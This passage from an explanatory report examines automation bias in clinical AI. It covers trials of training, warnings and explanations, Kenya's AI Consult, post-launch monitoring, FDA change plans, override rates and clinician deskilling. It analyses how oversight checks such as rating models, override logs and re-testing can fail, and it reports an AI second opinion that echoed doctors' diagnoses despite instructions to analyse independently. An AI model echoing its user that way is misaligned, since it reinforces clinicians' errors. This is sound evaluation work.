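There is also some evidence that knowing about AI helps. Puppart and Aru cite work by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". But people who teach themselves about machine learning may be more sceptical to begin with, so training everyone might not have the same effect.

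### A trial that would measure the effect of training

To find out whether a course works, researchers would have to randomise both the training and the errors. They could randomly assign half the clinicians to an AI literacy course and half to a course of the same length on another subject. All the clinicians would then judge the same vignettes. Each vignette would come with correct AI advice, wrong advice or none, chosen at random for each clinician. The graders would not know who had taken which course.

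The researchers would need to report separately how often clinicians rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. The table shows two hypothetical courses that raise the first rate by the same amount. In both examples, the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians who reject wrong advice always reach the right answer.

| | Reject wrong advice | Reject correct advice | Right answers in 1,000 cases |
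|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 40% | 10% | 850 |
| Course that improves detection | 60% | 10% | 870 |
| Course that makes clinicians suspicious | 60% | 20% | 780 |

Both courses would look equally good in a test that contained only wrong advice, but the second would leave patients worse off than no course at all. By the condition for useful review, if an AI is right 90% of the time, a course helps only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong advice by more than nine times as much as the rate for correct advice. In the Estonian trial, the rejection rate rose by 7 points for wrong advice and 18 points for correct advice. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the text would have improved the students' decisions only if ChatGPT had been right less than about 29% of the time.

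A trial of detection alone would not have to be large. For an 80% chance of noticing that a course had raised the catch rate from 40% to 55%, each group would need to judge this many pieces of wrong advice:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

One doctor's answers tend to resemble each other, so they are less informative than answers from different doctors. If each doctor saw six wrong recommendations, and the resemblance was as strong as Goh and colleagues allowed for in planning their trial, the number of answers needed in each group would rise by about half, to 255. That would take 43 doctors in each group, or about twice as many in total as in the planted-error trial in Lahore.

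It is harder to check whether training makes doctors reject correct advice more often. By the same method, a trial would need about 340 doctors, each seeing six correct recommendations, to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of correct advice rejected. With a 90% accurate AI, a rise of less than two percentage points would be enough to cancel a 15-point gain in catching errors, and a trial of that size would probably miss it.

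Researchers could also test the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu by attributing some of the wrong advice to a human colleague. If trained clinicians got better at rejecting the AI's errors but not the colleague's, the course would have taught them something specific to AI. A second test six months later would show whether the effect lasts. To discourage the untrained group from dropping out, organisers could promise them the AI course after the trial.

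### Certificates and tests with known errors

A test with planted errors shows how a clinician responds to a wrong output, which a certificate of attendance cannot show. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, describes a useful design for such tests, although her pilot examined a chatbot instead of clinicians. She pairs a case that experts have verified with a copy in which a single fact is wrong. The correct version shows whether people doubt accurate information needlessly, and because the two are otherwise identical, nobody can spot the wrong one by its style.

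A hospital could build such a test from its own tool's past outputs, including mistakes that clinicians have already reported. Suppose 30 clinicians each review 20 outputs, ten of them with a planted error, and together catch 180 of the 300 errors. The hospital would know that its staff catch about 60% of errors, give or take roughly eight points. Its estimate for any one clinician would be much less precise. A clinician who caught six of ten errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a short test is a poor basis for certifying or failing an individual.

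People also look harder when they know they are being tested. Planting errors in everyday work would give a more realistic figure, but someone would have to stop any that clinicians missed from reaching a patient.

Large hospitals could run much of the missing trial themselves. A hospital with 400 nurses cannot train them all in the same week, so some have to wait. If it randomly chose which half to train first, and tested all the nurses before training the second half, it would learn whether its course helps nurses catch its AI tool's errors.

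## Whether redesigning the tool or the workflow works better than training

Even if a course did help nurses catch errors, device engineers would treat it as a last resort. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the ways a manufacturer can control a risk, and EU law contains the same ranking. Under Annex I of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's medical device law, manufacturers must choose controls in this order:

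1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, add protective measures, such as alarms, against risks that remain.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

*Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, published by the British standards body BSI, gives examples of each kind of risk control. A manufacturer can design a single-use device that cannot be used twice, cover parts that could give an electric shock, or print a warning against reuse. A tired nurse can overlook the warning but cannot reuse a device that will not work again. Training comes last because it protects patients only if somebody remembers it at the right moment.

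The ranking does not prove that any particular redesign works. BSI says manufacturers must also verify that each control is effective and check for new risks it introduces.

### Errors that no design can remove

AI developers can sometimes follow the first step by removing the opportunity for an error. When Utah removed flecainide from Doctronic's list, for example, the AI could no longer renew it wrongly. But no design can make a sepsis score right about every patient, because some patients have normal-looking records until they are very ill. A large language model can also be wrong about almost anything a doctor asks. For these errors, developers have to rely on the second and third steps.

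The ranking is less helpful for medical AI, because many safeguards depend on the user. A cover over a live wire protects people who never notice it. A red light beside a wrong diagnosis helps only if the doctor sees it, takes it seriously and works out the right diagnosis. The light counts as an alarm, but it relies on much the same judgement as training does. Software that blocks any dose above a fixed limit relies less on judgement, but nobody can write a similar limit for diagnoses.

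In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance adds considerations specific to machine learning without changing the standard's process or requirements (NSF, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, 2026). It does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI (ISO, 2026), so their manufacturers have the general ranking but no matching guidance on how to apply it.

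### Explanations attached to a biased model

An early redesign idea was to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer, so they could reject bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced the software. The participants came from 13 US states, and The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw explanations and 231 did not.

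Clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician first judged two cases without AI and then six with it, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). In three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed, using figures from Healthcare Dive.

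| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet some of the explanations should have raised suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that these highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have known what the highlighting meant, or may have assumed the software had detected something they had missed.

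The software in that experiment is old now, but later studies have not found much more benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. When they also had explanations, it was 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

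*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four formats of explanation from a conversational AI with 22 doctors. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, but it affected how long doctors took and how much they trusted the system. Doctors trusted the system most with highlighted text. However, the cases were too easy to be a good test of accuracy. Doctors got about 96.5% of them right, making about 31 mistakes in 880 decisions, which is too few to compare four formats.

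### A trial of warnings

A tool can warn clinicians that its answer may be wrong instead of explaining the answer. The Lahore researchers who ran the planted-error trial tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. Each physician worked through six vignettes and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

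The warnings had two parts. The first was a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average was above that figure but below 100%.
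- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a redesign can help trained physicians work with an unreliable language model, although the true gain could be very small.

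The trial cannot show which part of the warning helped, because every physician in the treatment group saw both the stated accuracy and the traffic-light ratings. The stated accuracy might have made physicians check everything more carefully, in which case a hospital could display that number and skip the ratings. Or the ratings might have directed their attention to the bad recommendations. To separate the two effects, researchers would need more groups that each saw only one part.

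The gain is also an average over equal numbers of vignettes with right and wrong advice. Most clinical tools are wrong less than half the time, so the gain in practice depends on how much of the average came from each kind of vignette. The table shows three splits that average 7.6, and the gain each would imply for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Possible explanation | Change when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average change if 10% of advice is wrong |
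|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings help equally on all cases | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Warnings help only with wrong advice | +15.2 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Warnings also make physicians doubt good advice | +20.2 | −5.0 | −2.5 |

In the last case, the warnings that helped in the trial would make care slightly worse. The researchers planned to compare the effect across the three colours, which should help rule out some of these possibilities.

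The trial also does not show that warnings work better than training. Physicians in both groups had taken a course of at least ten hours, so the trial measured only what warnings added to training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, similarly trained physicians scored 14 points lower when given wrong advice. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants, so comparing them does not show that warnings halve that drop.

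### When the rating models share the error

A traffic light based on other models' ratings works only if those models detect the mistake. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations, and each of the three raters entirely misses the error in 30 of them. If the raters' misses are unrelated, all three will miss the error in only about three recommendations (100 × 0.3³). If they all miss the same 30, those 30 will get a green light, and a doctor might be more likely to accept them than if there had been no light.

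Language models can make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text, which may include outdated medical advice. The raters also receive the same description of the patient, so none of them can account for a pregnancy that nobody recorded.

The trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the planned raters. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations. It might still have detected the errors in the trial, because the researchers introduced them deliberately, but it would probably be worse at detecting its own errors. The traffic light may therefore be less reliable in a clinic than it was in the trial.

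Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 80%, two raters are 100% confident, and the third finds a serious problem and gives 50%. The average is 83%, so the light is orange, the same colour as for a recommendation that all three rate at 99%. Doctors who look at the number will see a difference, but they won't know that one model's rating was far below the others. A hospital could instead show the lowest rating, but this would produce more false warnings.

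### AI that responds to the clinician's reasoning

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), changed the order of work and what the AI did with a doctor's answer. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the doctor and then compare the two analyses. GPT-4 listed where the analyses agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis, and invited the doctor to discuss the results.

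The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians either to see the AI's analysis before giving their own or to answer first and then get the AI's second opinion. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they got it as a second opinion, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

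The 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at each case again rather than from the AI. A third group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from the second look.

The second opinion also did some harm. The researchers scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, because these are the answers a doctor would act on. After physicians saw the AI's opinion, these scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

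In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who had to commit to their own answer first. Cognitive forcing also did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. However, Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's answers. Doctors who rely heavily on an AI will do well when it is usually right, so the result does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

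The second opinion was also less independent than intended, even though the designers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers when making its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of cases where the AI went first. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistaken diagnosis could make the doctor more confident in it. In 10% of second-opinion cases, the system also failed to display the comparison that was the main point of the design.

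Everett and colleagues credit the design of their custom system for the improvement, because Goh and colleagues had found almost no gain from ordinary GPT-4 with the same vignettes and scoring. Physicians without AI did about equally well in the two trials, so this comparison is better than most. But only 8% of Everett's participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. A facilitator also showed Everett's participants how to paste the whole case into the system, which might have produced much of the gain even without special instructions to the AI. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to the custom system or ordinary GPT-4 and give both groups the same demonstration.

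### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest test of a redesigned tool in real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed the sound "on any other day" and credited an AI tool that checks her work.

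That tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work instead of the other way round. Each time an officer finishes part of the patient's record, GPT-4o looks for problems. A green tick means it has found none, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can still reject the advice.

Penda first tried a version that officers had to open themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The automatic version therefore changed the workflow as well as the software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied its introduction at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the officers access. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the AI.

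In the first month, officers got some initial training, but Penda did little to make them use the tool. At the start they left red alerts unresolved about as often as the alerts would have gone unresolved in the other group, where the software ran unseen. Penda then started an active campaign:

- Experienced colleagues coached officers and discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
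- Managers told each officer how often they left alerts red and how they compared with their peers.
- Penda publicly recognised officers and clinics that used the tool well.
- Coaches asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because some patients had already gone to collect their medicine by the time an alert appeared.

| Reduction in errors compared with officers without AI | First month | Next seven weeks |
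|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The first month's figures are compatible with no benefit, while the later ones show a clear reduction in rated errors. Coaching probably helped, but the study did not randomly assign it. Engineers had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and officers had gained experience. The intervals also overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference.

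The later result is therefore evidence for the combined effect of software, coaching and new habits. The package included training, but coaches used the clinic's own cases and each officer's own record rather than a general course on AI.

Some of the improvement in the quality ratings may have come from better record-keeping, because AI Consult prompted officers to write longer notes and the reviewers judged care from those notes. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

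Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green rating for diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those that ended red. A green rating therefore indicated a lower risk of error, but an officer who relied on it alone would still have missed many errors.

The officer also has to see the alert. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Red alerts were not displaying reliably then, and Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the officer saw them. In their review, they found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

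### Better notes and patient outcomes

In the 2025 study's follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial designed to measure outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

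Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw officers with AI and 24 saw officers without it.

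The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death would take more than 100,000 patients. But reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher, and a hospital that looked only at those ratings would have expected a clearer benefit for patients than the trial found.

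Officers often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of these 1,000 decisions were justified.

Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. That may have weakened the tool's effect, but comparing the two studies can't show whether it did, because one measured errors in records and the other measured patient outcomes. Stronger pressure to follow alerts might also lead officers to follow bad ones to get a good score for resolving red alerts. The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

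### Testing redesigns against training

The trial of warnings is the best evidence that a redesign can help when a language model gives wrong advice, but it is only one trial and it used written cases. AI Consult has the best evidence from real clinics, where it reduced rated errors as part of a package but did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. The system that responds to a doctor's reasoning raised scores, but nobody has shown that it works better than an ordinary chatbot used in the same way. Image-based explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

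None of these studies compared redesign with training, so none shows that redesign works better. Their gains also cannot be ranked against each other, because the 7.6 points in the trial of warnings measure the benefit of adding warnings to AI advice that was wrong half the time, while the 6.8 and 9.9 points in the trial by Everett and colleagues measure that of having AI at all.

A trial like the one needed to test a course could also compare the course with warnings if it had four groups of clinicians, who would get the course, warnings, both or neither. Comparing the group given both with the group given only warnings would show whether training helps clinicians respond to warnings, as the experience in Kenya suggests it might.

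Until someone runs such a trial, the engineers' ranking is a sensible guide to what a hospital should try first, particularly when a redesign can remove a dangerous use altogether. But each redesign still needs its own substantive test with the staff and workflow it is meant for. Penda's team had tested AI Consult extensively before launch, but they did not discover that it was often too slow to help during a visit until they watched officers at work.

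## Whether a validation still holds after the system is in use

Even a thorough test with a hospital's own staff shows only how they and the system performed at the time. Afterwards, the hospital's patients, equipment or treatments may change, the supplier may replace the model, and clinicians who use the system daily may lose some of their own skill. Any of these changes can mean that the test result no longer holds, even though the hospital's approval and training certificates remain unchanged.

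### Changes in patients, equipment and practice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, at least one large academic hospital switched off its commercial sepsis model, and alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals. In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) cite this as an example of "operational shift", in which conditions change at a hospital that already uses a model. They distinguish it from "institutional shift", in which a model performs differently because it has moved to a new hospital. A local test before launch can reveal institutional shift but not later changes at the hospital.

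A system's performance can change for ordinary reasons. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies and found changes in performance linked to patients' ages, new laboratory assays, scanner manufacturers and how hospital computers routed images. Suppose a laboratory adopts a blood test that gives readings 10% higher for the same patients. A risk score that uses those readings may then rate many patients as sicker than they are, even though nobody has changed the software.

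A hospital that keeps a record of such changes would know about the new blood test on the day it arrived. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends reassessing a tool after new devices, altered data feeds, shifts in the patient population or a redesigned workflow. This procedural check is quick and inexpensive, but it shows only that accuracy might have changed. It also misses gradual changes that nobody records, such as patients getting older or doctors starting to treat an illness earlier. To find out whether accuracy has changed, someone has to compare recent outputs with a reference standard.

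*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. Suppose a hospital takes 900 scans a month on an old scanner and 100 on a new one, and the AI is right about 90% of the old scanner's images but only 60% of the new one's. Overall accuracy is 87%, which looks like a small dip from 90%. Evaluators therefore need to measure accuracy separately for each hospital, generation of equipment and patient group.

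Checking whether a validation still holds requires more than one measure. In one study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, a model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but its predicted probabilities had become less accurate. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat too many or too few people.

In another of the reviewed studies, a model that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures performed steadily even though clinical conditions changed. An old validation can therefore still hold, but a hospital cannot tell whether its model has deteriorated without checking.

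### Changes to the model

A log of software versions is the quickest way to notice that a vendor has changed the model. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use instead of relying on the vendor's. The log does not show whether a new version is better or worse, so the hospital still has to test it.

A hospital that uses a large language model over the internet may not be told when the model changes unless its contract requires notice. It could check for changes by running the same 200 past cases, with agreed answers, through the model every week. Because the cases stay the same, a fall in the score would suggest a change in the model or its instructions rather than in the patients. The hospital would first have to run each case several times to measure how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed.

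A hospital could not use the same 200 cases to detect a change in its patients, because the cases would all be old. It needs recent cases.

### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device after FDA clearance usually has to apply again. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specific changes in advance, such as retraining the model on new data or making it compatible with another scanner. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it does not need a new application for each change. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three elements.

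The FDA recommends that manufacturers include substantive tests in the plan. For each change, a manufacturer should:

1. Collect test data that represent the intended patients, and keep them separate from the data used for training.
2. Choose the reference standard, the measures of performance and the pass marks in advance.
3. Compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
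4. Check that the change has not harmed other parts of the device's performance.
5. Record any failure that it cannot resolve, and not release that change.

Comparing each version with the original device prevents a slow decline. In the earlier example of devices cleared by similarity, detection fell from 90% to 78% over four generations. If each version also had to stay within three percentage points of the original, detection could not fall below 87%.

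A plan that includes these tests is much better evidence than a promise to follow good procedure. But the guidance is not binding and sets no general pass mark. Each manufacturer proposes its own, and the FDA reviews it. The tests measure the device's performance, so they may not show how a change affects the people who use it. A new version could make fewer errors that are harder to spot, and clinicians who caught half of the old errors might catch very few of the new ones.

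A plan can also allow a manufacturer to adapt its model to each hospital. This might make the model more accurate, but two hospitals with the same product would then use different versions, and neither could rely on the other's test. Software that the law does not treat as a medical device, including some decision support, can change without such a plan.

### Testing on past records and running silently

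A hospital that tests a system on last year's records has to hide anything clinicians did not yet know at the time of each prediction. The test puts nobody at risk and gives the hospital a baseline for later tests. But past records may be more complete than live ones, because staff have had time to add late results and correct mistakes.

Silent running deals with that problem because the system works from live data, though nobody acts on its outputs. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals use this period to record whether the necessary data arrived, which safety limits the system triggered and how often it disagreed with clinicians. The paper presents a design rather than a trial, but other teams have shown that silent running can find serious faults. El Arab and colleagues describe a model for children with swollen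 kidneys that performed much worse in its first silent trial than on past data. Its developers learned this before any clinician had relied on the model.

The silent period can be short if the disease is fairly common. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 5% have the disease, it will see about 62 cases in under six weeks, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about ten percentage points. A silent period cannot show what clinicians will do with the outputs, so the hospital also needs to test the system with clinicians using it.

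A tool is harder to evaluate once clinicians act on its alerts, because successful treatment can make correct alerts look false. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent the illness in 15 of the 30. An auditor who counts only the patients who became ill will find 15 correct alerts instead of 30 and may conclude that the score has become less accurate. If the supplier retrains the model on these records, it could learn to rate patients like the 15 as low risk. The pneumonia network had a similar error with asthma. One study in the review by El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring that accounted for the effect of treatment on outcomes could avoid harmful retraining.

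### Scheduled re-testing

Hellmeier and colleagues, some of whom work for a device maker, recommend re-testing a system on a fixed schedule, after events such as a safety incident or a change of procedure, and whenever continuous monitoring suggests a problem. A hospital could test often at first, then less often if results stay stable. If the system fails, the hospital can switch it off, but retraining it usually requires the manufacturer.

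How often a test is worth running depends on how many new cases the hospital sees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, it would need this many patients with the disease in each of the two periods it compares:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 290

A hospital with 50 cases a month would take nearly six months to collect them. It could detect a fall to 60% with about 79 cases, which would take roughly seven weeks. A test every three months would therefore probably detect a fall that large but could easily miss a ten-point decline. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their results to detect smaller changes sooner, but they would also have to check each site separately.

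The hospital should decide in advance how bad a result has to be before it acts. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, with an average of about 0.70. Without an agreed limit, managers' opinions of the system could determine whether they dismiss an AUC of 0.66 as a temporary drop or treat it as a reason to stop using the system.

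Re-testing also requires a reference standard that staff can obtain with reasonable effort. For a sepsis score, a program can extract diagnoses from the records, but clinicians have to check a language model's summaries by hand. A hospital is therefore likely to test fewer summaries.

### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are much easier to collect, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes them among the things a hospital should monitor. A low rate may mean either that clinicians agree with the system or that they have stopped checking its outputs.

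The table gives four invented examples. In each, clinicians review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, and overriding a correct output produces a wrong decision.

| Tool and users | AI errors | Errors overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, attentive users | 20 | 16 | 14 | 3% | 18 |
| Poor tool, inattentive users | 200 | 20 | 10 | 3% | 190 |
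| Poor tool, attentive users | 200 | 160 | 10 | 17% | 50 |
| Accurate tool, suspicious users | 20 | 16 | 154 | 17% | 158 |

The first two hospitals have the same override rate, but the second makes more than ten times as many wrong decisions. A manager who saw only the override rates might also worry more about the third hospital than the second, although the third hospital's clinicians protect patients from a bad tool far better.

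A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If the rate on one ward jumps from 3% to 17% in a month, something about the tool, the patients or the staff has probably changed. Xu and colleagues sensibly propose that repeated overrides should trigger a review. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because clinicians often fail to identify flawed models (The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, 2026).

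A hospital can tell the first two situations apart by auditing the outputs that clinicians accepted, which number 970 in each case. An independent reviewer who checked 200 of these at random against a reference standard would expect to find about one error at the first hospital and about 37 at the second. With this modest amount of extra work, the hospital can use its override log as substantive evidence.

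### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and staff can file them from the first day of use. AHRQ suggests adding AI-specific categories to hospitals' reporting systems and training risk managers to recognise how AI might have contributed to harm. It also recommends comparing a tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures.

But people can report an AI error only if they notice it and suspect the software. A nurse who gets a false alarm sees it immediately. When a tool fails to flag a patient with sepsis, there is no alert, and staff may blame a busy night or an unusual illness. Patients can seldom report these missed cases either because, as Duke-Margolis (2026) points out, the AI tools that health systems use are often largely invisible to them.

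The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. A hospital that encourages reporting may receive more reports than one with a worse tool. Reports are more useful as a reason to investigate. At one site in the review by El Arab and colleagues, experts assessed reported false positives and found that they varied with the scanner's manufacturer.

### Comparing an image with the device's own data

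Most of these methods find a problem only after the AI has been wrong about several patients. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes a check called Digital Similarity Analysis that would run before the AI reads an image.

The hospital would upload the patient's image to a secure service, which would compare its visual features with those of the images the manufacturer used to train and test the device. The test images would count for more, because they were used to check the device's performance. If the patient's image was very different from the manufacturer's, the doctor could decide not to use the AI, ask for another check of its output or trust the output less. The manufacturer would not have to publish its data.

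Paragon argues that this check would give a doctor more information than a description of the people in the training data. A data set may contain scans of many women in their sixties but none that looks like a particular woman's scan. The check could also detect an unfamiliar scanner from the first patient scanned on it, whereas re-testing might take months.

The idea is still a proposal. It covers only medical images, and researchers would need to work out how different an image must be before the service warns the doctor. Paragon also acknowledges that an unusual image does not mean the AI will fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unusual, and the AI is wrong on 15% of those and 5% of the rest. The service would warn about 15 of the 60 errors and miss the other 45. Doctors might also learn to ignore the warnings, because 85 of the 100 would be about correct outputs. The service also could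 not detect a change in how doctors treat a disease or in how well they review the AI's output.

### What hospitals do

Surveys suggest that many US hospitals test their models at least once. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 62.6% of hospitals that used machine learning in 2023 said they had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, and 70.7% said so in 2024. The share that had checked most or all models for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Fewer hospitals kept checking after launch. In 2024, 58.1% reported evaluating and monitoring models after they were in use.

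These figures may make testing look more thorough than it is. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a national survey in which hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated on their own data. A hospital could truthfully answer "all" after testing each model on a few dozen patients, even if some of the models did badly.

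The question also left out generative AI, which has spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to draft notes from recorded consultations. The kind of AI that hospitals have adopted most widely is therefore also the hardest to re-test.

The short article *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article does not name the review, so readers cannot easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

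The article's claim that human oversight "vanishes" at launch is too strong. A project may have had oversight that its researchers did not describe, and a clinician may still have reviewed every output even if nobody monitored the system as a whole. El Arab and colleagues found a few projects with continuing oversight. In one, consultants gave a second reading after launch, and the team looked for missed cases and investigated their causes. But El Arab and colleagues agree that direct evidence from live use is scarce, and most of the evidence they found came from radiology and from wealthy countries.

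### When clinicians lose their own skill

A hospital could re-test its software every month and still miss a decline in the skill of the people who review its output. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems highlight possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

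| | Patients | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

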